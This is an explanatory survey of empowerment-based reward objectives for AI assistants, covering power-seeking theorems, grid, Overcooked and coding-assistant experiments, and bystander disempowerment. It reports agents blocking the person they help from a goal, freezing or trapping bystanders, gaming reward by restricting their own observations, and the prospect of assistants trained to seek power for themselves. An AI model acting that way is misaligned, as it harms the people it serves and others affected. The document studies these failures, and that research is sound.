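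The general theorem requires the futures available on the right to include a copy of those on the left, after swapping the labels of some states. The agent must also have no other way to reach either set of futures. Then, for every reward function that favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that favours going right. Most reward functions favour the action with more options in the sense that, among all the ways to shuffle a set of rewards over the states, at least as many favour that action as favour the other one.

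The theorem therefore doesn't hold for every individual reward function. A person whose prize is in the left room gains nothing from a second room on the right. If a robot blocks the left passage to open the right one, it gives the person more options but keeps them from reaching the prize.

Giving a person extra options without taking any away is safe if they choose well, because they can ignore the ones they don't want. The theorem matters when a robot has to trade some options for others, and there the argument has several gaps:

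- **Goals aren't evenly spread.** Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of assigning rewards may be likelier than others. If the left room is the only bathroom, most people will want to go left.
- **A larger number of states isn't enough.** If the two rooms on the right are ten steps further away, their futures don't include a copy of the one on the left, and an impatient person may prefer the nearer room. The timing stops mattering only for agents that care about their long-run average reward.
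- **Gaining options can be a detour.** Turner and colleagues describe a place from which an agent can reach three end states, and another that leads more directly to two of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the best reachable reward averages 3/4 from the first place and 2/3 from the second. But going to the first place is optimal only a third of the time.

Myers and colleagues prove a more direct link between effective empowerment and a person's reward:

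$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

*J* is the person's expected return, averaged over the reward functions they might have. β measures how reliably they choose better actions, and *e* is about 2.718. High effective empowerment guarantees some minimum average return. The proof assumes that the possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states, that every state is reachable, and that the discount factor is close to 1. Like the theorem about the fork, this result gives no guarantee for a particular person with a particular goal.

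### A goal in a dead end

In a grid where people can move in four directions or stand still, someone in an open area has five possible moves, worth up to 2.32 bits. At the end of a corridor they have two, worth 1 bit. If the robot looks only one step ahead, it loses reward whenever the person goes to the end of the corridor. It can avoid this loss by blocking the entrance, even if the corridor contains the only thing the person wants. Franzmeyer and colleagues saw this happen in one of their experiments.

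They remedy this by choosing a longer horizon and a higher discount factor. If the robot looks twelve steps ahead in a small grid, the person has time to walk back out, so being in the corridor hardly reduces the number of cells they can reach. Blocking the entrance would remove the corridor's cells from the count, which gives the robot a reason to keep the entrance clear.

But a long horizon also makes the measure less sensitive to delay. Discrete choice over twelve steps counts a cell two steps away and one twelve steps away equally, so the robot has no reason to clear a shortcut. There may also be no natural horizon to choose. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows.

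### Options nobody wants

A measure that ignores goals also counts useless options. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show how serious this problem can be. In their example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can either let the person reach any of the goals or give them a board of seven switches that do nothing useful.

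With the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each of the three steps. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot helps instead, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, for a total of 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore gives the person the board, which makes every goal unattainable.

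Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure empowerment over the whole history, but counting only final states gives the same ranking. Three steps are enough to produce 64 patterns of switches, compared with five possible outcomes when the robot helps. Adding switches makes the difference arbitrarily large.

Empowerment does exclude some useless options. Du and colleagues point out that opening a door doesn't increase empowerment if the door is too small for the person or leads to a place they can already reach. But the switches count because they work and produce distinct states. Empowerment also includes options that a person doesn't know how to use. Turner and colleagues note a similar problem with their own measure of power. By that measure, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket is able to win, because one of their possible policies is to pick the right ticket, even though they can't know which one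 it is.

Effective empowerment works better on the board because it depends on what people actually do. Someone who only pursues their goal never touches the switches, so their actions convey no information about what happens next. If the robot helps, and each goal is equally likely, their actions convey 2 bits. But relying on actual behaviour is a problem when a person has given up on a door because it was always locked, since unlocking it doesn't increase their effective empowerment until they try it again.

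Effective empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a device with two settings that produces the chosen result 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If someone swaps the wires and the user keeps pressing the same buttons, the user never gets the result they want. The mutual information is 0.9 bits in both cases. A user who noticed the swap could adapt, but the measure gives an assistant no reason to fix the wiring.

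When there are no useless options or swapped wires, empowerment is a reasonable but imperfect guide to how attainable goals are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by how attainable the goals were, and the two rankings put a typical pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

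### Variety that comes from chance

Choice can also rise because the world has become less predictable. Suppose someone in a lift is equally likely to press either of two buttons. The table gives each measure in bits.

| What the buttons do | Logarithm of discrete choice | Entropic choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each goes to its own floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each goes to one of two floors at random, four floors in all | 2 | 2 | 1 |
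| Neither has any effect, and the lift goes to one of four floors at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both measures of choice rate the broken lifts above the working one. Conditioning on the robot's actions doesn't help, because the randomness comes from the lift. Empowerment correctly shows that the last lift gives the person no control, but it rates the first two equally, although only the first reliably takes people where they want to go. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) favours a measure based on attaining goals, partly because it can give reliable outcomes a higher rating.

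### People who want to commit

Many important goals involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. They call this conflict between goals and options perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, since nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

A longer horizon doesn't solve this problem. A person can walk back out of a dead-end corridor, but an irreversible decision leaves them with fewer options however far ahead the robot looks. Du and colleagues found a simple version of this problem in a game where an assistant helps a player land a spacecraft. When the assistant gave too much weight to the player's options, it kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land.

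Measures based on the person's policy also give lower scores when the person strongly prefers one option. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person can open one of three doors, worth 3, 0 and 0 points to them. With β = 1, they choose the best door 91% of the time, and their immediate choice is 0.53 bits. If a robot removes the prize, they become indifferent between the doors and their immediate choice rises to 1.58 bits. This about triples the robot's reward, even though the person has lost the only thing they wanted. Ordinary empowerment doesn't have this flaw, since it ignores the person's preferences.

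One response is to limit how much weight the robot gives to a person's options. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest treating choice as a constraint, which would let a robot stop increasing a person's choice once the person has enough. Heitzig and Potham instead expect a robot with their goal-based reward to ask for confirmation before an irreversible step and then obey, because the person couldn't otherwise attain the goal that requires this step. In their example, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot asks once.

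A robot could also use what it learns about the person. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal works better than empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and includes the right one. Heitzig and Potham suggest starting with no assumptions about which goals are likely, then giving some goals more weight as evidence comes in. The robot would keep many options open for a stranger, but would help someone it knows well do what they have decided to do, even if that closes off other options.

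## Experiments with agents that increase another's options

Researchers have tried these rewards in small grids, video games and a code editor. Nearly every test measures how well one chosen agent does with help, rather than how much harm the helper avoids, so large gains can outweigh a serious loss in the score.

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran experiments in grids with doors, a foraging game and a game of tag. In each, one agent (the leader) needs help from another (the helper) to succeed, and the helper is rewarded only for how much choice the leader has.

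### Doors and dead ends

In the first grid, the helper can open a door for the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The horizon limits how many steps of the leader's movement the helper counts, and the discount factor sets how much weight the helper gives to the leader's choice at later moments.

In the second grid, the leader's goal is inside a dead end. With a short horizon and the high discount factor, the helper blocked the leader from its goal.

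A made-up example shows why both settings matter. A room of five by five cells has a dead-end corridor, three cells long, leading off the middle of one side. The leader starts in the centre of the room, walks to the end of the corridor and stays there. With a horizon of three steps, it can reach 22 cells from the centre but only 4 from the end of the corridor. If the helper stands in the corridor's first cell, the leader has to wait at the entrance, where it can reach 14 cells. The table shows the helper's total discounted reward if it receives one point at every step for each cell the leader can reach.

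| Helper's settings | Leaves the corridor open | Blocks the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 3, discount factor 0.7 | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Horizon 3, discount factor 0.1 | 24.3 | 23.1 |
| Horizon 12, discount factor 0.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 |

Blocking the corridor puts a few of its cells out of the leader's reach right away but prevents a much larger drop in reachable cells several steps later. At a discount factor of 0.1, the later drop hardly matters, so the helper leaves the corridor open. At 0.7, it matters enough that the helper blocks the corridor. With a horizon of 12, the leader can reach all 28 cells from anywhere, including the dead end, so there is no drop to prevent.

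Franzmeyer and colleagues' remedy combines a longer horizon with a higher discount factor, but in the example, raising the discount factor alone can cause the failure. A horizon of 12 works here only because the corridor is short. From the end of a corridor twelve cells long, the leader could reach only 13 cells in twelve steps, and the helper would again have a reason to keep it out.

In the made-up room, the leader would have reached its goal if the helper had not been there. The helper therefore harms the one agent it is supposed to help. This raises the helper's own reward, so a designer who looked only at that reward would see an improvement.

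### Foraging and tag

Level-based foraging is a game in which every agent and every piece of food has a level. Agents standing next to a piece of food can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the food's level. A low-level leader therefore needs the helper to stand beside the right piece at the right time.

In the tag game, several adversaries chase the leader and three helpers try to protect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared helpers rewarded for how much choice the leader had with helpers that received the leader's own reward. The helpers rewarded for choice protected the leader better. Across the three environments, agents rewarded for another's choice did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

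Rewarding the helpers for the leader's choice worked better than rewarding them for the leader's goal, even though choice is only a stand-in for that goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the reward for choice is dense, meaning that it gives the helpers information at every step. The leader's own reward changes only when an adversary catches the leader, so a helper that blocks an adversary early gets no immediate sign that this was useful.

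Immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action, could serve as a dense reward. A leader with nobody near it might be equally likely to make any of five moves, which gives 2.32 bits. If an adversary is closing in from one side, the leader might make one move 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, which gives 0.67 bits. A helper that drives the adversary away increases its reward within a step or two.

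If this explanation is right, the result reflects how easily the helpers learn and isn't evidence that choice is the better objective. The leader's own reward measures captures, so no helper could beat one that maximized that reward perfectly. A considerate reward based on the leader's value would also be dense, since the leader's expected return falls as an adversary approaches. For a designer who knows what the leader wants, comparing choice with that reward would be fairer.

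Tag comes closer than the other games to measuring harm, because the helpers' job is to prevent it. But the adversaries cause that harm, and the number of captures doesn't show whether the helpers ever got in the leader's way.

### Estimating empowerment from random simulations

Du and colleagues' method, assistance via empowerment, simulates many random sequences of the person's actions from the current state and records where each one ends. It uses the variance of these final states as a simple proxy for the person's empowerment, and gives the assistant a higher reward when the variance is greater.

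This takes little computation in a small grid, but variance can rise when the number of options falls. Suppose a person can reach any of seven cells in a row, from three steps to the left to three steps to the right. If each is equally likely, the variance is 4 and the person has 2.81 bits of empowerment. If a robot leaves them only the two cells at the ends, the variance rises to 9 and empowerment falls to 1 bit.

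Random sequences also rarely complete tasks that take skill. With six possible actions at each step, a particular ten-step sequence, such as cooking and serving a dish, turns up about once in 60 million tries. The assistant would therefore measure almost no difference between a kitchen where the person can finish the dish and one where they can't.

### Learning from what the person does

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces the random simulations with empowerment via successor representations, a method that estimates effective empowerment from the person's observed actions.

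The method compares two predictions about the future, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that doesn't. If knowing the action makes the prediction much better, the action had a large effect. The assistant learns as follows:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program draws moments from this store and pairs each with a state that followed a random number of steps later.
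3. A neural network learns to give these real pairs high scores and mismatched pairs low ones. It sees the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
4. A second network learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
5. The program subtracts the second score from the first, and the difference becomes the assistant's reward.
6. The assistant updates its policy by reinforcement learning, and the process starts again with new experience.

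Learning by telling real pairs from mismatched ones is called contrastive learning. Once training has converged, each score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}$$

where *s* is the current state, *g* is the later state, and *a*ᴿ and *a*ᴴ are the actions of the robot and the human. The constant is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The average of the logarithm is the mutual information.

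Suppose a person at a fork is equally likely to go left or right. If both paths are clear and the person goes left, they end up on the left with probability 1. If their action were unknown, that probability would be 1/2. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, so the assistant earns 1 bit. If a block on the left path forces the person to the right whatever they try, the ratio is 1 and the assistant earns nothing. The assistant therefore has a reason to move the block if it can.

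Myers and colleagues first tested this in a grid that Du and colleagues had designed. A simulated human tries to reach a goal, and the assistant can push blocks out of the way one step at a time. With the original two blocks, both empowerment methods had similar final results, though the newer one learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the newer method did much better, and the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

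The comparison also included two methods that work out what the person wants. One infers the person's goal and needs a model of how the world works, while the other infers a reward function from the person's behaviour. Both failed on all but the easiest version.

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes together. The simulated human had learned to play by imitating recorded behaviour. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

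| Kitchen | Successor representations | Reward inference | Assistance via empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The newer method beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. In the cramped room, the older method earned less than a tenth of what the random assistant did, even though it trained the assistant to empower the cook. Reward inference also did much worse than random there. Both assistants presumably got in the way or failed to pass on ingredients, but the totals don't show which, or how much of the damage a harm penalty would have prevented.

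One episode in the Coordination Ring shows what the newer assistant learned. One pot is nearly full and another is empty. The human puts an onion in the empty pot, and the assistant adds another onion to the same pot. Following the human's lead makes their choice matter more, but it isn't necessarily the most efficient way to help, since filling the other pot might have produced a soup sooner.

Two further experiments tested parts of the design. In the first, an assistant that looked only for the most empowering action at each step did far worse than one that planned ahead with a discount factor of 0.9. In the second, leaving the assistant's own action out of the two predictions slowed learning, especially with many blocks. Myers and colleagues suggest that including the action removes uncertainty about what caused the later state.

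The method is risky when the assistant and the person see different things, because it assumes that they share the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might increase its reward that way without helping anyone. They also didn't test the method with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated players.

### A coding assistant that stops early

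*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a later experiment with language models and human participants. Ordinary coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, and a programmer who accepts it has to repair the rest. The assistant in this experiment was trained to stop before that point.

The training signal needs no ratings from users. Ellis and colleagues take an existing program and cut it at a random place. A language model then estimates how likely the actual continuation is, given only the code so far and not the problem it is meant to solve. They keep the longest stretch for which

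$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

Here the function with the hat is the model's probability for the whole stretch, and η is a threshold. The assistant learns to write that stretch and stop. With η = 0.32, the probability has to stay above about 0.8. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the probability of the first three together is 0.92, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55. The assistant therefore learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

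Writing predictable text gives a programmer little empowerment because the text carries little information. Effective empowerment over one step is the mutual information between the programmer's next piece of text and the rest of the program, which can't exceed the entropy of that next piece. If everyone would write the same thing, the programmer has almost no influence by writing it, so the assistant might as well write it for them.

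A choice can be hard to predict and still make little difference to the program, such as whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "result". The entropy is only an upper limit, so the assistant stops at such places too. It can also write something that is easy to predict but wrong for this particular program, because the model used to pick the training text isn't given the problem.

Ellis and colleagues trained three small models on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others. A larger language model played the programmer. At each turn it accepted or rejected a suggestion, or declared the program finished. If the program wasn't finished, it wrote up to ten tokens (short pieces of text) itself and waited for the next suggestion. The table shows the share of programs that passed every test, compared with the best of the other methods in the full results. The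 other methods were the untrained model, with or without a limit on length, and models trained to continue the code for a fixed or random length.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empowerment training | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
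| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empowerment training performed best in all six pairings, although its lead in the fifth row is about as large as the standard error. The abstract's 192% improvement is relative to an assistant trained to continue the code for a set length. The improvement over the next-best method ranges from 10% to 151%.

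None of the comparisons included the simulated programmer working alone. An assistant can lower the success rate by introducing bugs, so the scores don't show whether the best assistant helped the programmer or just did less damage than the others. A control without an assistant would have distinguished these possibilities. A harm-only term with inaction as its baseline would require the same comparison.

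The results show that how often a user accepts an assistant's suggestions can be a poor measure of how much the assistant helps. When Llama 3.3 70B played the programmer, it accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama 3.1 8B limited to ten tokens, and only 32% of those from the version with empowerment training. Yet it solved 15.6% of the problems with the untrained assistant and 28.2% with the trained one.

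Ellis and colleagues therefore also used a score that takes the programmer's effort into account. A failed program scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \,+\, 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

If the programmer reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200, a correct program scores 0.82. Long suggestions lower the score even if the programmer rejects them. Empowerment training also scored highest on this measure in all six pairings.

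In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant had empowerment training, and the other was a model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Empowerment training | Untrained, 20 tokens |
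|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions shown per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), while the preference is less likely to be (p = 0.015). Participants rejected or ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, so participants accepted fewer, about 17 each compared with 21. They seem to have preferred it mainly because it interrupted them less and left them less to clean up.

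This study used a much looser threshold than the simulations. A small pilot had favoured η = 4, which lets the assistant extend a suggestion until its overall probability falls to about 6%. The preference therefore isn't evidence for the strict 80% rule that produced the results with simulated programmers.

Deleted characters are the closest thing to a measure of harm in any of these experiments, because they reflect extra work the assistant caused the user, but they don't capture mistakes the user never notices. The study also didn't compare how many participants solved their problem with each assistant. That comparison would have been hard to interpret, because everyone had already worked on the same problem alone. All the problems were exercises with clear specifications, and Ellis and colleagues caution that ordinary software may need a better estimate of what is predictable.

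They also point out that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment instead of the user's, which would make it seek power in general.

### Groups in which every agent seeks empowerment

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied how agents behave around one another when their only task is to pursue empowerment. Each agent chooses the action that leads to the most empowerment either for itself (an egoistic agent) or for one other agent that the designer specifies (an altruistic agent).

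When several agents act at once, each one's movements disturb the others. The method treats an agent's own actions as a signal and everyone else's as noise. If an agent is trying to control a single quantity, such as its position along a line, its empowerment in bits is

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{effect of its own actions}}{\text{background noise} + \text{interference from others}}\right)$$

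where the quantities in the fraction are variances. With an effect of 15 and background noise of 1, an agent on its own has 2 bits. If a neighbour adds interference of 4, the agent has only 1 bit.

The neighbour's interference depends on how it uses its own power to act, which in turn depends on the interference it receives. The method therefore finds the best use of power for one agent at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no agent can gain by changing, which is a Nash equilibrium. Each agent then picks its next action assuming the others will do nothing for that step. To keep the calculation manageable, the method also approximates the effects of small actions as linear.

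In the first experiment, Shah and colleagues joined two pendulums with a tendon, so that neither could move without pulling on the other. Although their rewards did not refer to cooperation or dominance, the two egoistic agents cooperated when they had similar strength, but when one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

Two evenly matched agents may cooperate only because neither can get its way alone, and they may stop as soon as one becomes stronger. A test of altruism between equals wouldn't distinguish such agents from agents that value each other's options.

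The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents, based on a standard model in which each agent influences the direction of those nearby. Such a flock normally ends up moving in one direction, but with egoistic empowerment it split into two bands heading in opposite directions.

Small differences in the measure can greatly change the outcome. Shah and colleagues compare their flock with earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to maximize the number of different views they could reach. This also keeps options open, but those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. The outcome therefore depends on what an agent can observe about its future as well as on how many futures it has.

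The formula also implies that an altruistic agent can increase another's empowerment just by moving to where it disturbs them less, because its own actions are part of the interference. In the example with a neighbour, an altruistic neighbour that moved out of range would raise the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 2.

But the altruistic rule counts only the empowerment of the one agent the designer has named. In a flock of 125, a helper could raise that agent's empowerment by getting in the way of the other 123, and the helper would lose no reward for it.

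## Protecting the options of people the agent is not helping

An assistant can expand one person's options by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few available meeting rooms. The manager can call a meeting at any time, while the rest of the team struggles to find a room. The assistant's reward depends only on the manager's options, so the team's lost flexibility doesn't affect it.

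The other team members are bystanders, people whom the assistant affects but isn't trying to help. The experiments with doors, kitchens and code editors had no bystanders, so they couldn't show whether helping one person harmed another.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues measure the loss with effective empowerment, looking *H* steps ahead from each moment and adding up the results. While the assistant follows policy π_A, person *i*'s total is

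$$J_i(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I\big(A^i_{t:t+H-1};\, S_{t+H} \mid s_t\big)\right]$$

Bystander disempowerment is the difference between the bystander's total under a reference assistant and under the trained one:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D* is positive. This can happen even if the bystander can still reach every state. For example, if a door opens and closes on the assistant's schedule, the bystander can still get through it, but no longer whenever they choose.

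Yang and colleagues use an assistant that picks its actions at random as the baseline, and they call this "no assistance". But a random assistant differs from an absent one because it pushes things around and may trap or free the bystander by accident.

The paper also proves a theorem about when the assistant disempowers the bystander. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. One example is closing off a narrow passage in a way that helps the user and shuts the bystander out. If the trained assistant chooses trade-off actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander loses more from them than they gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently, then the trained assistant disempowers the bystander.

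Stated in words, the theorem is close to bookkeeping, because it doesn't say when training will produce an assistant that chooses such actions. The formal version also counts some losses more than once. It multiplies the discounted number of trade-off actions by the loss from each, but each loss already covers the bystander's whole future. Suppose a trade-off action at every step lowers the bystander's empowerment by 0.1 bits, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted loss is 1 bit, but the theorem multiplies it by a discounted count of 10 actions and gets 10 bits. It could therefore predict disempowerment even if a gain of 5 bits elsewhere left the bystander better off.

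### Results from 400 layouts

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Both follow fixed path-planning programs, and only the assistant learns. The layouts start with boxes next to the user, who needs help to get past them.

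The assistant had one of four levels of capability, with 100 layouts for each. At the lowest level, it had a body and could push adjacent boxes. At the second, it could also pull them. At the third, it had no body and could move any box on the grid. At the highest, it could also freeze the bystander for three steps at any time.

In each layout, the researchers trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to help the user reach their current goal (goal inference). The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under the random assistant.

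| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar rates when the assistant had a body, and the differences in those two rows could easily be due to chance. The differences in the other two rows are much too large to be due to chance. Both objectives used the same layouts, so the gap must come from what the assistants learned to do.

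These rates count any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. An assistant that was as likely to raise that empowerment as to lower it would therefore disempower the bystander in about half the layouts, and four of the eight rates are within two standard errors of 50%. In the two cells with the lowest rates, the bystander was usually at least as well off as with the random assistant. The study shows that an assistant with no bystander in its objective often leaves one worse off, but only the 96% rate is evidence that it almost always does.

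### Why one assistant froze the bystander

Yang and colleagues suggest that the gap between 27% and 96% arises because an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise that may get in the user's way. Freezing the bystander removes the noise. According to the paper's appendix, this assistant can observe the user's goal, so wrong guesses about the goal don't explain its behaviour.

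The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating short random futures in which the bystander also moves at random. Its estimate already assumes that the bystander will wander, so the assistant has less reason to stop them.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. If it is right, the low rate depends on how the program estimates empowerment, and an assistant that predicted the bystander's path accurately might freeze them more often. The baseline may also contribute, because the random assistant presumably freezes the bystander now and then too, which would lower the empowerment that the trained assistant has to match.

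Greater capability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. When the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% once the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to pick one that harms somebody else. This assistant also no longer has a body that can stand in the way.

### Four ways to lose control

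To see what was going wrong, Yang and colleagues watched assistants in the layouts with the most disempowerment at each level of capability.

An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them toward the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach the square. This happened when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, but not when it pursued the user's goal, because that goal took it elsewhere.

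Another assistant, which could also pull boxes, moved boxes from the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user headed that way. Results varied a lot between training runs, so not every assistant learned to do this.

In the third case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so freeing the bystander never helped the user reach it. The loss was greater when the assistant pursued the user's goal than when it maximized the user's empowerment. Maximizing empowerment gives the assistant at least some reason to open up the corner, because the user could then go there too.

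Whether the trapped bystander has lost anything depends on the baseline. A random assistant eventually moves the box by accident, so the bystander is worse off with the trained assistant than with the random one. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing, so a harm-only term with inaction as its baseline would not penalize the trained assistant.

The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. A freeze lasts three steps, which is also how far ahead the researchers measured empowerment, so it removes nearly all of the bystander's measured control.

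All these bystanders kept following the same path-planning program, no matter how often the assistant blocked them. A person would probably go around, complain or push back.

### Adding the two people's empowerment together

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's:

$$\max_{\pi_A} \; J_U(\pi_A) + J_B(\pi_A)$$

Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 more layouts, in which a person has to pick up a key before entering the goal square. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The summed objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest.

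The bystander also earned more reward across the 106 layouts, but the user earned significantly less. Some loss is expected, since an assistant that serves two people can't always do what is best for one of them. Even when the bystander's empowerment increases, it may still be lower than it was under the random assistant.

The equal weights are arbitrary, and Yang and colleagues know of no objective way to choose better ones. The assistant also has to know what actions are available to each bystander, which becomes unrealistic in a crowd.

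With a sum, a large gain for one person can also offset a large loss to another. Suppose the user and the bystander can each reach four goals, so each has 2 bits. If the assistant raised the user to 32 goals by leaving the bystander with only one, the user would have 5 bits and the bystander would have none. The total would rise from 4 to 5 bits, so the assistant would do it if it could.

### Counting goals and protecting people with few of them

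Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that makes such trades harder. Their robot considers a wide set of goals each person might have, without guessing which one they actually hold. For each goal *g*, it estimates V_h(*s*, *g*), the probability that person *h* would reach the goal from state *s* if they pursued it, discounted for delay. It then computes

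$$X_h(s) = \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s)$$

*W* is the person's power in bits. If someone can reach any of *k* goals with certainty, *X* is *k* and *W* is log₂ *k*.

The exponent ζ is above 1, which gives reliable outcomes more weight. The lifts from the earlier comparison of choice and empowerment illustrate this, with each floor as a possible goal and ζ = 2. A lift with two buttons that each go to their own floor gives the passenger 1 bit. If each button goes to one of two floors at random, the passenger can reach any of four floors with probability 1/2. *X* is then 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the passenger has 0 bits. If the buttons do nothing and the lift picks one of the four floors at random, *X* is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and the passenger has −2 bits.

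The robot's reward combines everyone's power:

$$U_r(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}$$

Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, so each person contributes 1/*X* to the sum, and the robot's reward is higher when the sum is small. A person's contribution falls by 0.5 when they go from one goal to two, but by only about 0.0001 when they go from 100 to 101. The exponent η, also above 1, discourages the robot from giving everyone little power at one time in exchange for more at another.

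The table applies this to the user and bystander, with η = 1 for simplicity.

| What the assistant does | User's goals | Bystander's goals | Sum in bits | Heitzig and Potham's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.50 |
| Helps the user and leaves the bystander one goal | 32 | 1 | 5 | −1.03 |
| Helps the user and takes one goal from the bystander | 32 | 3 | 6.58 | −0.36 |

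The new objective rules out the second action but still favours the third, which takes an option from the bystander. A term that counts only losses would penalize both actions.

### A person's last choice

The protection is strongest for someone who can choose between just two things. Suppose two people each have such a choice, so *X* is 2 for both. Before the robot acts, its reward is

$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = -1$$

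If the robot takes away one person's choice, leaving them a single goal, and raises the other person to *n* goals, the reward becomes

$$-\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)$$

This is below −1 for every *n*. Even if the other person gains a million goals, the reward is −1.000001. No gain for the other person can make up for one person losing their last choice.

That argument covers only one other person. With three people who have two goals each, the reward starts at −1.5. If the robot leaves one person with no choice and gives each of the others *n* goals, the reward is −(1 + 2/*n*). This is better than −1.5 when *n* is above 4, so the robot gets a higher reward by leaving one person with no choice if the other two get five goals each.

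In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham give the general rule. Gains to *k* others who start with two goals each can never make up for the loss if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

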